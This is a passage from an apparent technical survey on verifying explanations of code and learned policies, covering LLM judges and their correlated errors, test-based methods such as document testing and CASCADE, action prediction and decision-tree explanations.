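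Asking a model to explain its judgment can make the judgment worse. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct and one faulty solution, and asked whether the code met the written requirement. One prompt asked only for yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected version. The models rejected more of the correct solutions when they had to explain and correct them. Jin and Chen had expected the opposite, since writing out reasons usually helps a model think, but asking for a correction implies that the code is faulty.

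The prompt's wording also determines what counts as an inconsistency. A prompt in *CCISolver* (2025) limits the judge to factual contradictions, excluding typing errors and unclear comments, but DCIChecker's prompts list vagueness as a type of inconsistency. The first judge should therefore pass the description "Process some data", and the second should flag it. Even with the explicit instruction, DCIChecker recognised only 26 of 40 descriptions that Shi and colleagues had deliberately made vague, compared with at least 38 of 40 for every other subtype. Whether a description is too vague depends on what the reader needs from it, and the prompt doesn't mention a reader.

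So a precision or recall figure applies only to the model and question used to measure it. Suppose an overseer gives a judge the warehouse robot's explanation, "The robot stops whenever a person is within two metres", together with a record of its encounters. If she asks "Does the record support this?", the judge may overlook a few exceptions. It may instead report a person at 1.99 metres for whom the robot stopped slightly late if she asks it to "Find an encounter that contradicts this". The overseer needs to measure both kinds of error for the wording she plans to use, and again whenever she changes the wording or the model. The models in these experiments are all at least a year old, so their exact rates will not carry over to current ones.

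### What a judge can read when the artifact is a network

All of these checks give the judge the artifact itself, because code is text. A judge can't read a policy's rule from its weights, and it can't be given a small set of relevant parts. A function's chain of calls soon ends, but a neuron in a typical network takes input from every neuron in the layer below, and so on down to the input. The judge therefore has to read a substitute for the policy or component, and its verdict applies only to that substitute.

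The closest thing to code is a decision tree that imitates the policy. A judge can read whole branches, so it can notice that the two-metre test applies only to people ahead, which a search for the number misses. But the tree is itself a kind of explanation, and it may be wrong in just the cases that matter. If it matches the policy in 95% of situations, the other 5% could well include most of the rare ones, such as a person approaching from behind, because the tree had few examples of them to learn from. A judge can then flag a true explanation, or pass a false one, even if it reads the tree correctly.

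Records of behaviour avoid that problem because they show what the policy did, but they may not cover the cases where the explanation fails. If everyone in the record approached from the front, the record fully supports the false explanation, and even a careful judge will conclude that the two agree. Checking a long record also requires counting, which a program does more reliably than a language model. It is better for the model to turn the explanation into a condition, such as "distance under two metres, action not stop", and for a program to count the matching entries. The model's verdict is then no longer needed, but someone should check that the condition means the same thing as the explanation.

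To judge an explanation of a neuron or feature, a language model usually sees a set of texts and how strongly the component responded to each, instead of the component itself. These tend to be the texts that activated it most. If a feature responds strongly to country names and weakly to all other proper names, such a set would make it look like it responds only to country names, and the judge would have no reason to object to the label "country names".

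One part of DCIChecker, its search for calls that send data out, carries over unchanged. An AI system usually acts on the world through ordinary software, and many of the effects that an explanation should disclose happen there. If the warehouse robot uploads photographs of people, networking code sends them, not the policy's weights. The search would find that code, and a judge could compare it with the explanation. DCIChecker caught all 40 undeclared data leaks in the artificial test set.

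### When the judge shares the explainer's mistakes

Using the model that wrote an explanation to judge it is often convenient, because the model is already available and has the evidence, but whatever led it to a false explanation is likely to lead it to accept that explanation afterwards. For example, if it generalised too quickly from a record in which everyone approached the robot from the front, it will probably make the same mistake when it rereads the record.

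Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured the effect by having 37 models solve problems and judge solutions on nine problem sets, including logic puzzles, mathematics and factual questions. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their own model family than weaker ones did, but slightly fewer from other families. Even across families, judges accepted more wrong solutions from solvers whose answers tended to resemble their own. Judging helped most in mathematics and logic, where checking an answer can be easier than finding one, and least with factual recall, where a judge that doesn't know the fact has nothing to check against. Following a decision tree is more like the logic puzzles, while deciding what a set of texts has in common probably relies more on knowledge.

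An alternative explanation is that some judges accept almost anything, or that some models write especially persuasive wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tests this with questions about medical images. Six models each judged all the wrong answers the six had produced, without being told which model wrote each one. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency and for how convincing each model's wrong answers were, all six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than those of the other models.

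Using a judge from another company helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used strong models' answers as the key for grading other models, the weaker models' scores were too high, because the key counted a wrong answer as correct whenever the strong model had made the same mistake. This is worrying for explanations, since a cheap model may well write thousands of them and a stronger one grade them.

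The most recent measurements concern models close to the current frontier. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases with known answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The paper converts the correlation into an effective number of independent judges. For n judges with average error correlation ρ,

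n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Three judges with ρ = 0.56 count as 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges. Ten smaller open models, with an average correlation of 0.21, count as about 3.5.

A second judge helps an overseer only if it catches errors the first one makes. If each judge errs in a share p of cases and their errors have correlation ρ, both err in a share p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 8% and ρ = 0.56, both err in 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. The second judge is therefore also wrong in nearly 60% of the cases that the first gets wrong.

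Some of this correlation may come from errors in the reference answers. If a few of the 400 answers were wrong, accurate judges would all appear to err on those cases. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation among the ten open models. But those models were already wrong in more than a third of cases, so this is weak evidence about judges whose total error rate is 8%. Difficult cases seem a less likely cause, because adjusting for how hard the open models found each case left the correlation between frontier models almost unchanged.

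Mixing strong and weak judges gives more independent votes but doesn't always make the majority vote more accurate. The errors of frontier models and open models had a correlation of only 0.07, and a panel of six frontier and five open models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than that of the three frontier models from different companies (93.3%). The votes were more independent partly because the weak judges made mistakes on easier cases.

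None of these experiments involved explanations of policies or components, where the judge and the explainer also tend to share evidence. Two models from different companies that read the same record of frontal encounters can make the same mistake even if they have nothing else in common. Giving the judge different evidence, such as encounters the explainer never saw, may therefore help more than choosing a judge from a different company.

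## Turning an explanation into tests and running them

Running the artifact gives a checker evidence that neither the explainer nor a judge has seen. A person or a language model starts with only the explanation, turns it into claims of the form "when X, then Y", writes tests for each claim, runs them on the artifact and counts the failures. For example, a tester might turn "The robot stops whenever a person is within two metres" into the claim "when a person stands 1.5 metres behind the robot, it stops". If the robot keeps moving, the first run of that test shows that the explanation is false, even if the tester has never seen the robot's weights or a record of its past encounters.

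A language model that writes the tests can misread the explanation, but it does not decide whether they pass. It should not see the artifact being explained while it writes them, because it may then write tests based on what the artifact does, and those will pass even if the explanation is wrong.

### Random tests of claims about null

*@tComment* (Tan, Marinov and colleagues, 2012) applied this idea only to documentation describing what a Java method, or function, does when it receives "null", a value meaning "no object", in place of an object. The tool searches the standard documentation tags for the word "null". If a word like "not" or "never" appears within three words of it, the tool's rules predict that the method will throw an exception, an error signal that interrupts the program. Otherwise they predict that the method will run normally. In samples from seven projects, these crude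 rules interpreted 97% to 100% of the tags correctly, because Java developers phrase such comments in much the same way.

A random test generator then produces sequences of method calls, and the tool compares each outcome with the one it predicted from the comment. In JodaTime, a library for dates and times, the comment on a method called `setPeriod` described one input as "the chronology to use, not null". A random test passed null, and the method ran without an error. The tool flagged the mismatch, and JodaTime's developers corrected the comment.

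The tool raised 68 flags, and 29 were real inconsistencies, a precision of 43%. Most flags were of two kinds. When a method ran normally although its comment implied an exception, 22 of 30 flags were right. When a method threw an exception although its comment allowed null, only 4 of 34 were right, since the exception often had another cause, such as a second input that the comment did not cover. A policy can also fail a test for another reason. For example, the warehouse robot may fail to stop because the floor is wet.

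The tool's random calls also tested only 433 of the 2,479 expectations it had inferred from the comments.

### Tests that a language model writes from the text

A language model can read a claim about anything and aim a test at it. In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (2024), Kang, Milliken and Yoo used one to test comments that language models had written. To measure how common inaccurate comments were, they first had three models each comment on 180 Java methods, then checked all 540 comments by hand. At least half of StarCoder's comments contained a false statement, as did about a third of GPT-3's (actually GPT-3.5) and a fifth of GPT-4's.

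They then tried nine existing methods for detecting inaccurate comments on 141 GPT-3 comments whose accuracy was clear. The methods included DocChecker, the detector by Panthaplackel and colleagues, two prompts that asked GPT-3 directly, and four measures of textual similarity. None of the nine scores differed significantly between accurate and inaccurate comments (the smallest p-value was 0.156). A sample of 141 could be too small to reveal a weak relationship, but a weak one would be of little use for filtering comments.

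The false statements in GPT-3's comments fell into four groups:

- *Wrong intent.* A comment said that a method accepted every compression format on a list, but the developers supported only some of them.
- *Invented reference.* A comment mentioned a method called `addOption` that did not exist in the relevant classes.
- *Missing context.* A comment said that a returned object included its start and end positions in the source code. The object's own code, which GPT-3 had not seen, contained no such positions.
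- *Misread code.* A comment said that a method threw an exception for a negative input, when the code in front of GPT-3 returned the value "not a number".

Tests suit the last two, which were also the most common. A lookup would find the invented reference, and only the developers could correct the wrong intent.

The procedure, called document testing, uses two prompts. In the first, GPT-3 is given the comment and the method's signature (its name and inputs), but not the code, and writes claims in the form "WHEN [condition], THEN the method does [behavior]". In the second, it writes three tests of each claim. This prompt includes the information needed to write a working test, such as how to create the relevant objects and examples of existing tests. A program then runs the tests that compile. In one case, according to the comment, a method returned null for an unknown column name. When the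 test called the method with the name "UnknownCol", the method threw an exception instead, so a developer could see at once which statement was false.

Some tests fail on accurate comments. Nearly every test of one such comment failed because the tests tried to read a file that didn't exist. Another comment only marked a method as "deprecated", meaning that developers should stop using it. GPT-3 added a claim that calling the method would have no effect, and the test of that claim failed.

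### How much a failure should count

An incorrect test can fail even when the comment is accurate, so Kang, Milliken and Yoo treat each result as evidence and combine the results with Bayes' rule. A test passes with probability p₁ if the comment is accurate and p₂ if it is inaccurate, and the method assumes only that p₁ is larger than p₂. The calculation is convenient to write in terms of odds, which are the probability that the comment is accurate divided by the probability that it is not.

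Each pass multiplies the odds by p₁/p₂, which is more than 1. Each failure multiplies them by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂), which is less than 1. After n_p passes and n_f failures,

odds after testing = odds before × (p₁/p₂)^n_p × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂))^n_f.

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

log(odds after) = log(odds before) + n_p log(p₁/p₂) + n_f log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the same for every comment, so it doesn't affect how they rank. Dividing the rest by log(p₁/p₂), which is positive, leaves the score

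n_p − w·n_f, where w = −log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂)) / log(p₁/p₂).

The paper prints the inverse of this ratio for w, but its derivation gives the version used here. Suppose accurate comments pass 80% of their tests and inaccurate ones pass 60%. A pass multiplies the odds that a comment is accurate by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, and a failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.4, which halves them. The weight w is 0.693/0.288, or about 2.4, so it takes between two and three passes to offset one failure.

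In the experiments, the score worked best with w above 10, and the main results use w = 100. At that weight, comments are ranked by their number of failures, and passes only break ties. A high weight probably works best because the researchers labelled a comment inaccurate if it contained even one false statement. The formula assumes that every test of an inaccurate comment has the same raised chance of failing, but most of the tests concern true statements.

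For example, suppose a comment makes five claims, one of them false, and each claim gets three tests. If all the tests are good, 12 pass and 3 fail. With w = 2.4 the comment scores 12 − 7.2 = 4.8, which is higher than the 3 that an accurate comment with one claim and three passes would score. With w = 100 it scores −288. A high weight solves that problem but penalizes long comments, because each additional claim adds another chance of a wrong test. It would probably be fairer to score each claim separately and flag a comment based on its worst claim.

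Document testing separated accurate from inaccurate comments better than any of the nine older methods, but still only modestly. Its ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen accurate comment scores higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one, was 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing. On StarCoder's comments it was 0.63. With one cut-off, the method rejected 46% of the inaccurate comments and kept 72% of the accurate ones. If a third of all comments were inaccurate, fewer than half of those it rejected would be inaccurate, so the method could prioritise comments for review but couldn't replace the reviewer.

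GPT-3 wrote both the comments and the tests. When it was asked directly whether a comment matched the code, its answers were not significantly related to the correct ones. The tests did better because their results came from running the Java program.

### A second version built from the same text

Most of the remaining trouble comes from bad tests, and *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to filter them out. Its main example is `startsWithAny`, a method from a widely used Java library that checks whether a text begins with any of several strings. The documentation called the check "case insensitive", so "HELLO World!" should count as starting with "hell", but the method is case sensitive. The mistake is easy to miss because the comparison happens several calls further down. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini whether the method contained an inconsistency,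 it usually answered no.

CASCADE works in five steps:

1. A language model lists the testable claims in the documentation.
2. It writes a test for each claim. If the tests don't compile, the model gets three attempts to repair them, after which CASCADE gives up and raises no flag.
3. CASCADE runs the tests on the original method. If they all pass, it stops without a flag.
4. If any fail, the model writes a second version of the method from the documentation, with the original code removed.
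5. CASCADE runs the same tests on the second version and compares the results.

| Original | Second version | What CASCADE concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Nothing is wrong here |
| Fails | Fails | The test is probably wrong, so ignore it |
| Fails | Passes | The original probably contradicts the documentation |
| Passes | Fails | The second version is probably wrong, so raise no flag for this method |

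It flags the method only if at least one test falls in the third row and none falls in the fourth. For `startsWithAny`, one test expects "true" for "HELLO World!" and "hell". The original returns "false". The second version ignores case, as documented, and returns "true", so the test falls in the third row.

Now suppose the model misreads "any" as "all" and writes a test that expects "false" for "Hello world!" with the strings "H", "He" and "world". Both versions return "true", so the test fails on both and CASCADE ignores it. The paper gives this example with lowercase "h" and "he", and describes the test as failing on both versions. But the original version would not match "h" to "H", so it would return "false" and the test would pass. The second version would return "true", and the test would fail. That result belongs in the fourth row, so CASCADE would discard a correct flag because of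 one bad test.

The filter removes most of the failing tests. CASCADE generated about eight tests per method on average. About 2.4 of these failed on the original, and only 0.4 failed on the original and then passed on the second version.

### What the second version gains and costs

Kiecker and colleagues tested CASCADE on inconsistencies that developers had found and corrected. The researchers read 4,474 changes to Java projects, looking for ones that corrected a false statement in the documentation without changing the code. They found 107 affected methods, of which 71 were in projects they could still get to run. Each has a counterpart with the corrected documentation. They added 743 other methods from the same classes, which they presumed consistent because the developers hadn't touched them.

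| Detector | Precision, half inconsistent | Recall | Precision, 10% inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking whether code and documentation are consistent | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Prompt asking whether there is an inconsistency | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Agreement of at least three out of four prompts | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| DocChecker | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| C4RLLaMA | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
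| CASCADE | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

CASCADE has by far the highest precision, at 0.88, but it misses about four in five inconsistencies. Its precision is also uncertain. Only 15 of 17 flags were right, so the true value could be from about 0.65 to 0.97. Across all 814 consistent methods, CASCADE raised 31 false alarms. At these rates, its precision would be about 0.10 if only 2% of methods were inconsistent. That estimate may be slightly low, because 29 of the 31 false alarms were for methods that were only presumed consistent, and some of those may have had unnoticed errors.

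Shi and colleagues report far better scores for DCIChecker, but they tested it on tool descriptions instead of Java comments and used a stronger model. The scores therefore do not show that reading code works better than running tests.

The wording of the two prompts had the opposite effect from the wording of DCIChecker's. GPT-4.1 mini flagged more methods when asked whether the documentation was consistent than when asked to find an inconsistency. Its written reasons suggest this happened because the first question led it to complain about style and missing error handling, while the second led it to look for a specific word or line that was wrong.

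The corrected counterparts also show whether a detector that rightly flags a method accepts the same method with the corrected documentation. CASCADE did so 87% of the time and C4RLLaMA 48%. DocChecker almost never did, which means its correct flags had little to do with the errors.

On the balanced data, flagging every method with a failed test caught 41 inconsistencies and raised 27 false alarms. Requiring the second version to pass the failed test left 17 correct flags and 3 false ones, removing 24 of each. The rule against tests that go the other way removed two more correct flags and one more false one.

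Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on the base rate of inconsistent methods. When half the methods are inconsistent, it removes one correct flag for every false one, which is a poor trade for anyone who wants to find errors. When only 10% are inconsistent, it removes many more false alarms than correct flags. Without it, precision at that rate would be about 0.15, assuming the same specificity. The simplest prompt in the table does equally well without running anything.

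The researchers also ran development versions of CASCADE, mostly with an older model, on current projects in Java, C# and Rust. They reported 13 previously unknown inconsistencies, and the projects' developers have fixed 10. In the nine projects listed in the results, CASCADE flagged 74 of 7,756 methods. Thirty of the flags were correct, a precision of 41%, although 17 of the 30 were too minor to report. Precision across all 34 projects the team checked may be lower, because the list appears to include only projects with a confirmed inconsistency.

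One of the 13 was a fault in the code. A C# method was documented as returning a random whole number between two limits, but it crashed when the lower limit was close to the largest number the format allows. Few people comparing the documentation with the code would think to try such a limit.

### Omissions and unstated assumptions

Tests derived from an explanation normally cannot reveal an omission, because they try only what the explanation mentions. CASCADE nevertheless found one in the documentation of a Rust library for financial modelling. A method in the library stores a new value and returns the difference between the new value and the old one, but its documentation mentioned only the storing. The language model wrote tests that checked whether the method returned the new value, as such methods usually do. The original code failed these tests, and the second version passed because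 it did return the new value.

The same mechanism produces false alarms. The researchers found that, in CASCADE's remaining errors on the balanced data, the tests and the second version relied on the same wrong assumption about something the documentation left open. Because the same model writes both from the same text, the second version does little to guard against misunderstandings that the text makes likely.

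*Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (Eghbali, Liu and Pradel, 2026) sets out to find and fix omissions in documentation. It calls documentation equivalent to a function if a language model can regenerate the function's code from it. Its tool, Documentary, has a model write code from the documentation, compares the result with the original, adds whatever was missing to the documentation and tries again, normally up to five times. With GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, the regenerated code behaved like the original in the projects' own tests for 127 of 238 functions (53%), compared with 34% when the same model wrote the documentation in a single attempt.

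Documentary prompts the model to judge whether the two pieces of code are equivalent. When the model answered yes, tests confirmed the equivalence only 66% of the time. Eghbali and colleagues acknowledge that running both versions is more reliable, but this requires inputs that exercise all of the function's behaviour, and the model lacks information about which inputs are valid.

A successful rebuild also doesn't prove that the documentation is complete and true, because the model can fill gaps from the rest of the source file. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the related point that a text can be good enough to reconstruct a network's internal state even when its claims about what that state does are false.

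### What the method needs from a learned policy

A learned policy meets the most basic requirement for testing because anyone with access to it can run it, and a simulator makes thousands of runs practical. Claims about its behaviour can therefore go through the same steps as claims about code. However, each step needs something that takes almost no extra work to get from a Java method but is harder to get from a policy.

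A tester can pass any values to a Java method, but testing a policy means putting it in a situation, which sometimes can't be done directly. In *RevengeBench*, a benchmark by Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026), language models try to work out the rules of hidden game-playing policies. The models can't place a policy in a position of their choice, so they write opponents whose moves steer the game towards that position. A simulator usually lets the tester set the position directly, but the tester may then create one that could never arise, such as a person standing inside a shelf.

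Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran into this problem with a driving simulator. Each test situation consists of 66 numbers, covering the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles, and nobody could check by hand that every combination is feasible. They therefore counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy completed the same drive. Failure on both sides is also the third row of CASCADE's table, but here it suggests an impossible task instead of a bad test.

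For explanations, that filter can discard too many failures. Suppose a person steps out half a metre in front of the warehouse robot while it is travelling at full speed. No policy could stop in time, so the filter would discard the failure. Yet the explanation "The robot stops whenever a person is within two metres" is false in that situation, and someone working near the robot would want to know. The filter also doesn't measure how often a feasible situation occurs.

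An explanation of a policy needs a tolerance for exceptions. In code, one valid failing test establishes a contradiction, but applying this CASCADE rule to policies would flag many acceptable explanations. If an explanation may be wrong in up to 5% of encounters, a policy exactly at that limit will fail at least one of 20 tests 64% of the time. The tester therefore has to estimate the failure rate separately for each kind of situation. If the robot stops in 59 out of 59 independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than 5% of the time. Doing this for four directions of approach would take 236 trials. A complete failure takes far fewer trials to detect. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of three failures in the first three trials from behind would be only 1 in 8,000.

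These calculations assume that the tester samples situations as they occur in use, whereas a search for failures deliberately samples them differently. In a simulated walking task studied by Kang, You and colleagues, the most productive search method made the robot fall in 3.3% of its tests, compared with 1.8% for random testing. Searching is better for discovering that direction matters, but the tester then needs ordinary samples to measure how much it matters in use.

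Pass-or-fail scoring can also be too coarse for actions that vary in size. Rahmani and colleagues score actions by their distance from the right one, because a poker player who bets 90 chips instead of 100 is much closer to the target than one who folds. Likewise, a robot that slows to a crawl is closer to a predicted stop than one that drives on. The tester should decide in advance what speed counts as stopping.

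The second version is the hardest part to carry over. A language model can easily turn the robot's sentence into code that brakes when someone is within two metres, but the sentence doesn't cover what the robot does the rest of the time. A practical compromise is to let the original policy drive and override it only in the situations the explanation covers. If the model has misread the sentence and written a test that requires a stop at three metres, the combined policy will fail that test too, and the tester can ignore it. This won't catch a mistake that the test and the override share, such as measuring distance from the robot's centre when the explanation refers to its edge.

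Rebuilding a whole policy from a description is much less reliable. In one condition of *RevengeBench*, models reconstructed hidden policies using only written summaries of the policies' behaviour. The reconstructions were scored by how much they differed from the originals, from 0 (the same actions) to 1. GPT-5 averaged 0.17 from the summaries, compared with 0.15 when it could study the games and run its own experiments. GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.35 from the summaries and 0.23 with games and experiments. A baseline that picked other policies from the pool at random also scored 0.35. These hidden policies were programs of at most a few hundred lines, and a one-sentence explanation of a neural network leaves far more to guess. When the robot and a fully rebuilt policy disagree about something the explanation never mentions, the rebuilt policy's action is mostly the language model's guess, so only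 disagreements over stated claims should count against the explanation.

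## Checking explanations of a policy's decisions

Another way to test an explanation of a policy, called action prediction, is to see whether it helps someone predict the policy's next action. A reader gets the explanation and a description of a situation, but no access to the policy, and predicts what the policy will do. The tester then runs the policy to get the correct answer, just as document testing and CASCADE run the code. The reader can be a person or a language model, and the explanation usually comes from a separate language model.

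*Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses action prediction both to train an explainer and to score it. The explainer receives the context of a decision, but not the decision itself, and describes the reasoning behind it. GPT-4o then infers the decision from the context and the description. In SMAC, a set of combat tasks from the game StarCraft II, GPT-4o inferred 76.4% of decisions correctly, compared with 58.2% when the explainer had only learned to imitate good examples.

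An explanation can make this test too easy by naming the decision. When Yang and colleagues masked any such mention, accuracy in SMAC fell only to 74.3%. But masking doesn't remove hints such as "The floor ahead is slippery", which suggests that a robot will stop, even if the policy was responding to a person. Training may encourage such hints, because it rewards any text that lets a reader recover the decision, whether or not the text is true.

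A safer test is to have the reader predict the policy's action in a new situation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns language models explaining themselves, proposes that an observer make such predictions with and without the explanation, and that only the improvement in accuracy count in the explanation's favour. Suppose the warehouse robot stops only for people ahead of it, but a reader expects it to stop for anyone within two metres. If 90% of the people who come that close approach from the front, she is right 90% of the time without any explanation. Telling her "The robot stops whenever a person is within two metres" leaves her at 90%, so the gain is zero. Telling her "The robot stops only for people ahead" would take her to 100%, a gain of 10 percentage points.

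### Explanations written from a decision tree

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) train a decision tree to imitate the policy, then use the tree as evidence for a language model that explains the policy's decisions. They collect situations from the policy's runs and the tree's own runs, and fit the tree to the actions the policy takes in those situations. For each decision, they follow the tree from its root to the chosen action and give the language model the tests along that path.

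The main task is a simulated search and rescue in a grid of 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The agents follow one of three hand-written strategies, so the researchers know the true reason for every move. *Rescue* agents deal with rubble and victims as they find them, *Search* agents explore every room first, and *Fixed* agents ignore both and walk a set route. GPT-4 explained moves given either the tree path, a sample of recorded situations and actions, or only the current situation and move.

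The researchers then counted hallucinations, meaning false facts or faulty reasoning. The rates for the first and last conditions come from an earlier version of the work, which Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) published as *Understanding Your Agent*:

| Strategy and situation | With tree path | With neither path nor records |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue, distant goal | 12% | 38% |
| Rescue, goal one step away | 0% | 12% |
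| Rescue, move that also fits Search | 5% | 32% |
| Search, distant goal | 15% | 60% |
| Search, goal one step away | 8% | 32% |
| Search, move that also fits Rescue | 15% | 22% |
| Fixed | 5% | 30% |

Giving GPT-4 recorded behaviour sometimes led to more hallucinations than giving it no evidence. For Fixed agents, 57% of the explanations based on recorded behaviour contained hallucinations. With less information, GPT-4 made fewer specific statements and so had fewer chances to be wrong.

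GPT-4 also tended to assume that an agent was acting sensibly. When a Search agent made a move that a Rescue agent might also have made, explanations based on the tree path identified the strategy 90% of the time, while those based on records or on the current situation never did. Better evidence may not always be enough. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) tested language models on robots controlled by behaviour trees, explicit control programs that let researchers trace the causes of decisions. The models seldom recovered the true cause of a decision, even with all the necessary information in the prompt.

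### Why a correct prediction does not certify the text

After each explanation, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the agent's next action. They found no significant correlation between hallucination and the accuracy of these predictions. The correlation between the hallucination rates in the table and the matching accuracy figures is about −0.12, but 14 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

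Two of their results show how far prediction and explanation can come apart:

| Case | Explanation right about the strategy | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed agents, explained from records | 5% | 65% |
| Rescue agents one step from their goal, explained from the tree path | 100% | 40% |

In the first case, GPT-4 detected that the agent kept moving north and south and could rule out moves through the outer walls, so it could predict the next step without identifying why the agent was moving that way. In the second, the explanation was right about the current goal, but the agent was about to reach that goal and the tree path contained little about what came next. A wrong prediction therefore doesn't show that the explanation is wrong either.

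These results are only a weak test of the explanations, because GPT-4 made its predictions from explanations it had written itself and could still see the evidence they were based on. Zhang and colleagues also ran a study in which 29 people watched an agent move and predicted its next action before and after reading an explanation. They predicted better with explanations based on the tree path than with explanations based on records or with no explanation. They did about as well with the tree-path explanations as with ones written by a human expert. Hallucinations had no significant effect on their accuracy.

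A false statement in an explanation affects a reader's prediction of what the policy will do only if the prediction depends on that statement. If an explanation correctly states that the engineer is heading for rubble to the east, but adds an imaginary victim in the west, the reader will still predict a move to the east. Testing the claim about the victim requires looking in the western room. A checker should therefore split an explanation into claims and test each one, as in document testing.

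Readers may not notice such errors. In the study, the hallucinations people marked were not significantly associated with the real ones. The researchers conclude that people can't reliably detect hallucinations, but the estimate is very imprecise. The odds of people marking an explanation could have been anywhere from about a quarter to ten times as high when it contained a hallucination as when it didn't.

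### How closely the tree matches the policy

An explanation based on a decision tree can describe the tree accurately but be wrong about the policy, so Zhang and colleagues compared the two over 5,000 episodes. The trees' actions matched the policy's 83% to 100% of the time in search and rescue, 78% in Pacman and 75% in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent has to reach a particular object.

The method explains a decision only when the tree and the policy choose the same action. This avoids explaining a move the policy didn't make, but the two can still choose the same action for different reasons. The restriction also leaves about a quarter of decisions in BabyAI unexplained, and some of these may be the unusual ones that an overseer most wants to understand.

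The explanation's errors about the tree can add to the tree's errors about the policy. If an explanation predicts the tree's action in 95% of situations, and the tree matches the policy in 83%, the explanation may predict the policy's action in anywhere from 78% to 88% of situations, depending on how often the two kinds of error coincide. Finding the actual figure requires comparing the explanation's predictions directly with the policy's actions.

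An overall match rate can also hide poor predictions of rare actions. Terra and colleagues turned explanations into rules for MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. One set of rules matched 88% of the recorded actions, but the average of the match rates for each action was only 63%.

Small mismatches can have large effects once the rules are in control. In CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, the rules matched about 73% of recorded actions but averaged only 17% of the highest score when they controlled the cart. One wrong push can tip the pole into a position that the policy would never have reached and that the records don't cover. To test whether an explanation predicts a whole sequence of actions, testers should therefore run the rules as well as compare them with the records.

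### Summaries of a whole policy

Someone deciding whether to deploy a policy needs to know its general habits as well as its reasons for single actions. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) summarizes these habits. A program converts 50 recorded episodes into text, and GPT-4 Turbo writes ten summaries. The program then represents each summary's meaning as a list of numbers, averages the lists and keeps the summary fifth closest to the average. This is meant to avoid summaries that are very general or very specific, but it doesn't select for accuracy, so a mistake that most of the ten share would probably remain in the chosen summary.

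The researchers tested the method on seven agents in simple grid worlds. Six graduate students with reinforcement learning experience watched about two minutes of video of each agent they assessed and wrote their own summaries. With half credit for partial matches, the generated summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students accepted 82% of the generated points. They rejected, for example, the statement that an agent "frequently checks for walls". Two minutes of video is enough to recognise a common habit but not to rule out rare exceptions.

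In a second study, 192 people compared the written summaries with video highlights, and 75.5% preferred the text for understanding an agent's overall behaviour. They then tried to identify which agent in three short videos matched a summary. They did better than chance with either text or highlights, with no significant difference between the two. For one agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

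This agent could see only the squares close to it. According to the language model's summary, it moved forward until it met an obstacle and then turned, following the wall on its right. One participant wrote that the summary had revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using". But the agent was a neural network and contained no such code. The language model had inferred the rule from the agent's movements, and the participant mistook the rule for a description of how the agent worked internally.

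Picking one agent out of three is also an easy test, since a summary with several false details may still fit the right video best. A stricter test would check each habit separately, for example by putting the agent in front of walls in many places and counting how often it turns as the summary predicts.

### Exact answers from a model checker

A model checker can calculate exactly what running a policy can only estimate, if someone has written down how the environment works. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) uses a model checker as the oracle for testing explainers. It describes each environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. Some states are goals, and others may be unsafe.

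The model checker, a program called Storm, computes V(s), the highest probability of eventually reaching a goal from state s under any policy. It also computes Q(s, a), the probability of reaching a goal after taking action a and then acting as well as possible. With V equal to 1 at the goals,

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′, and V(s) = the largest Q(s, a).

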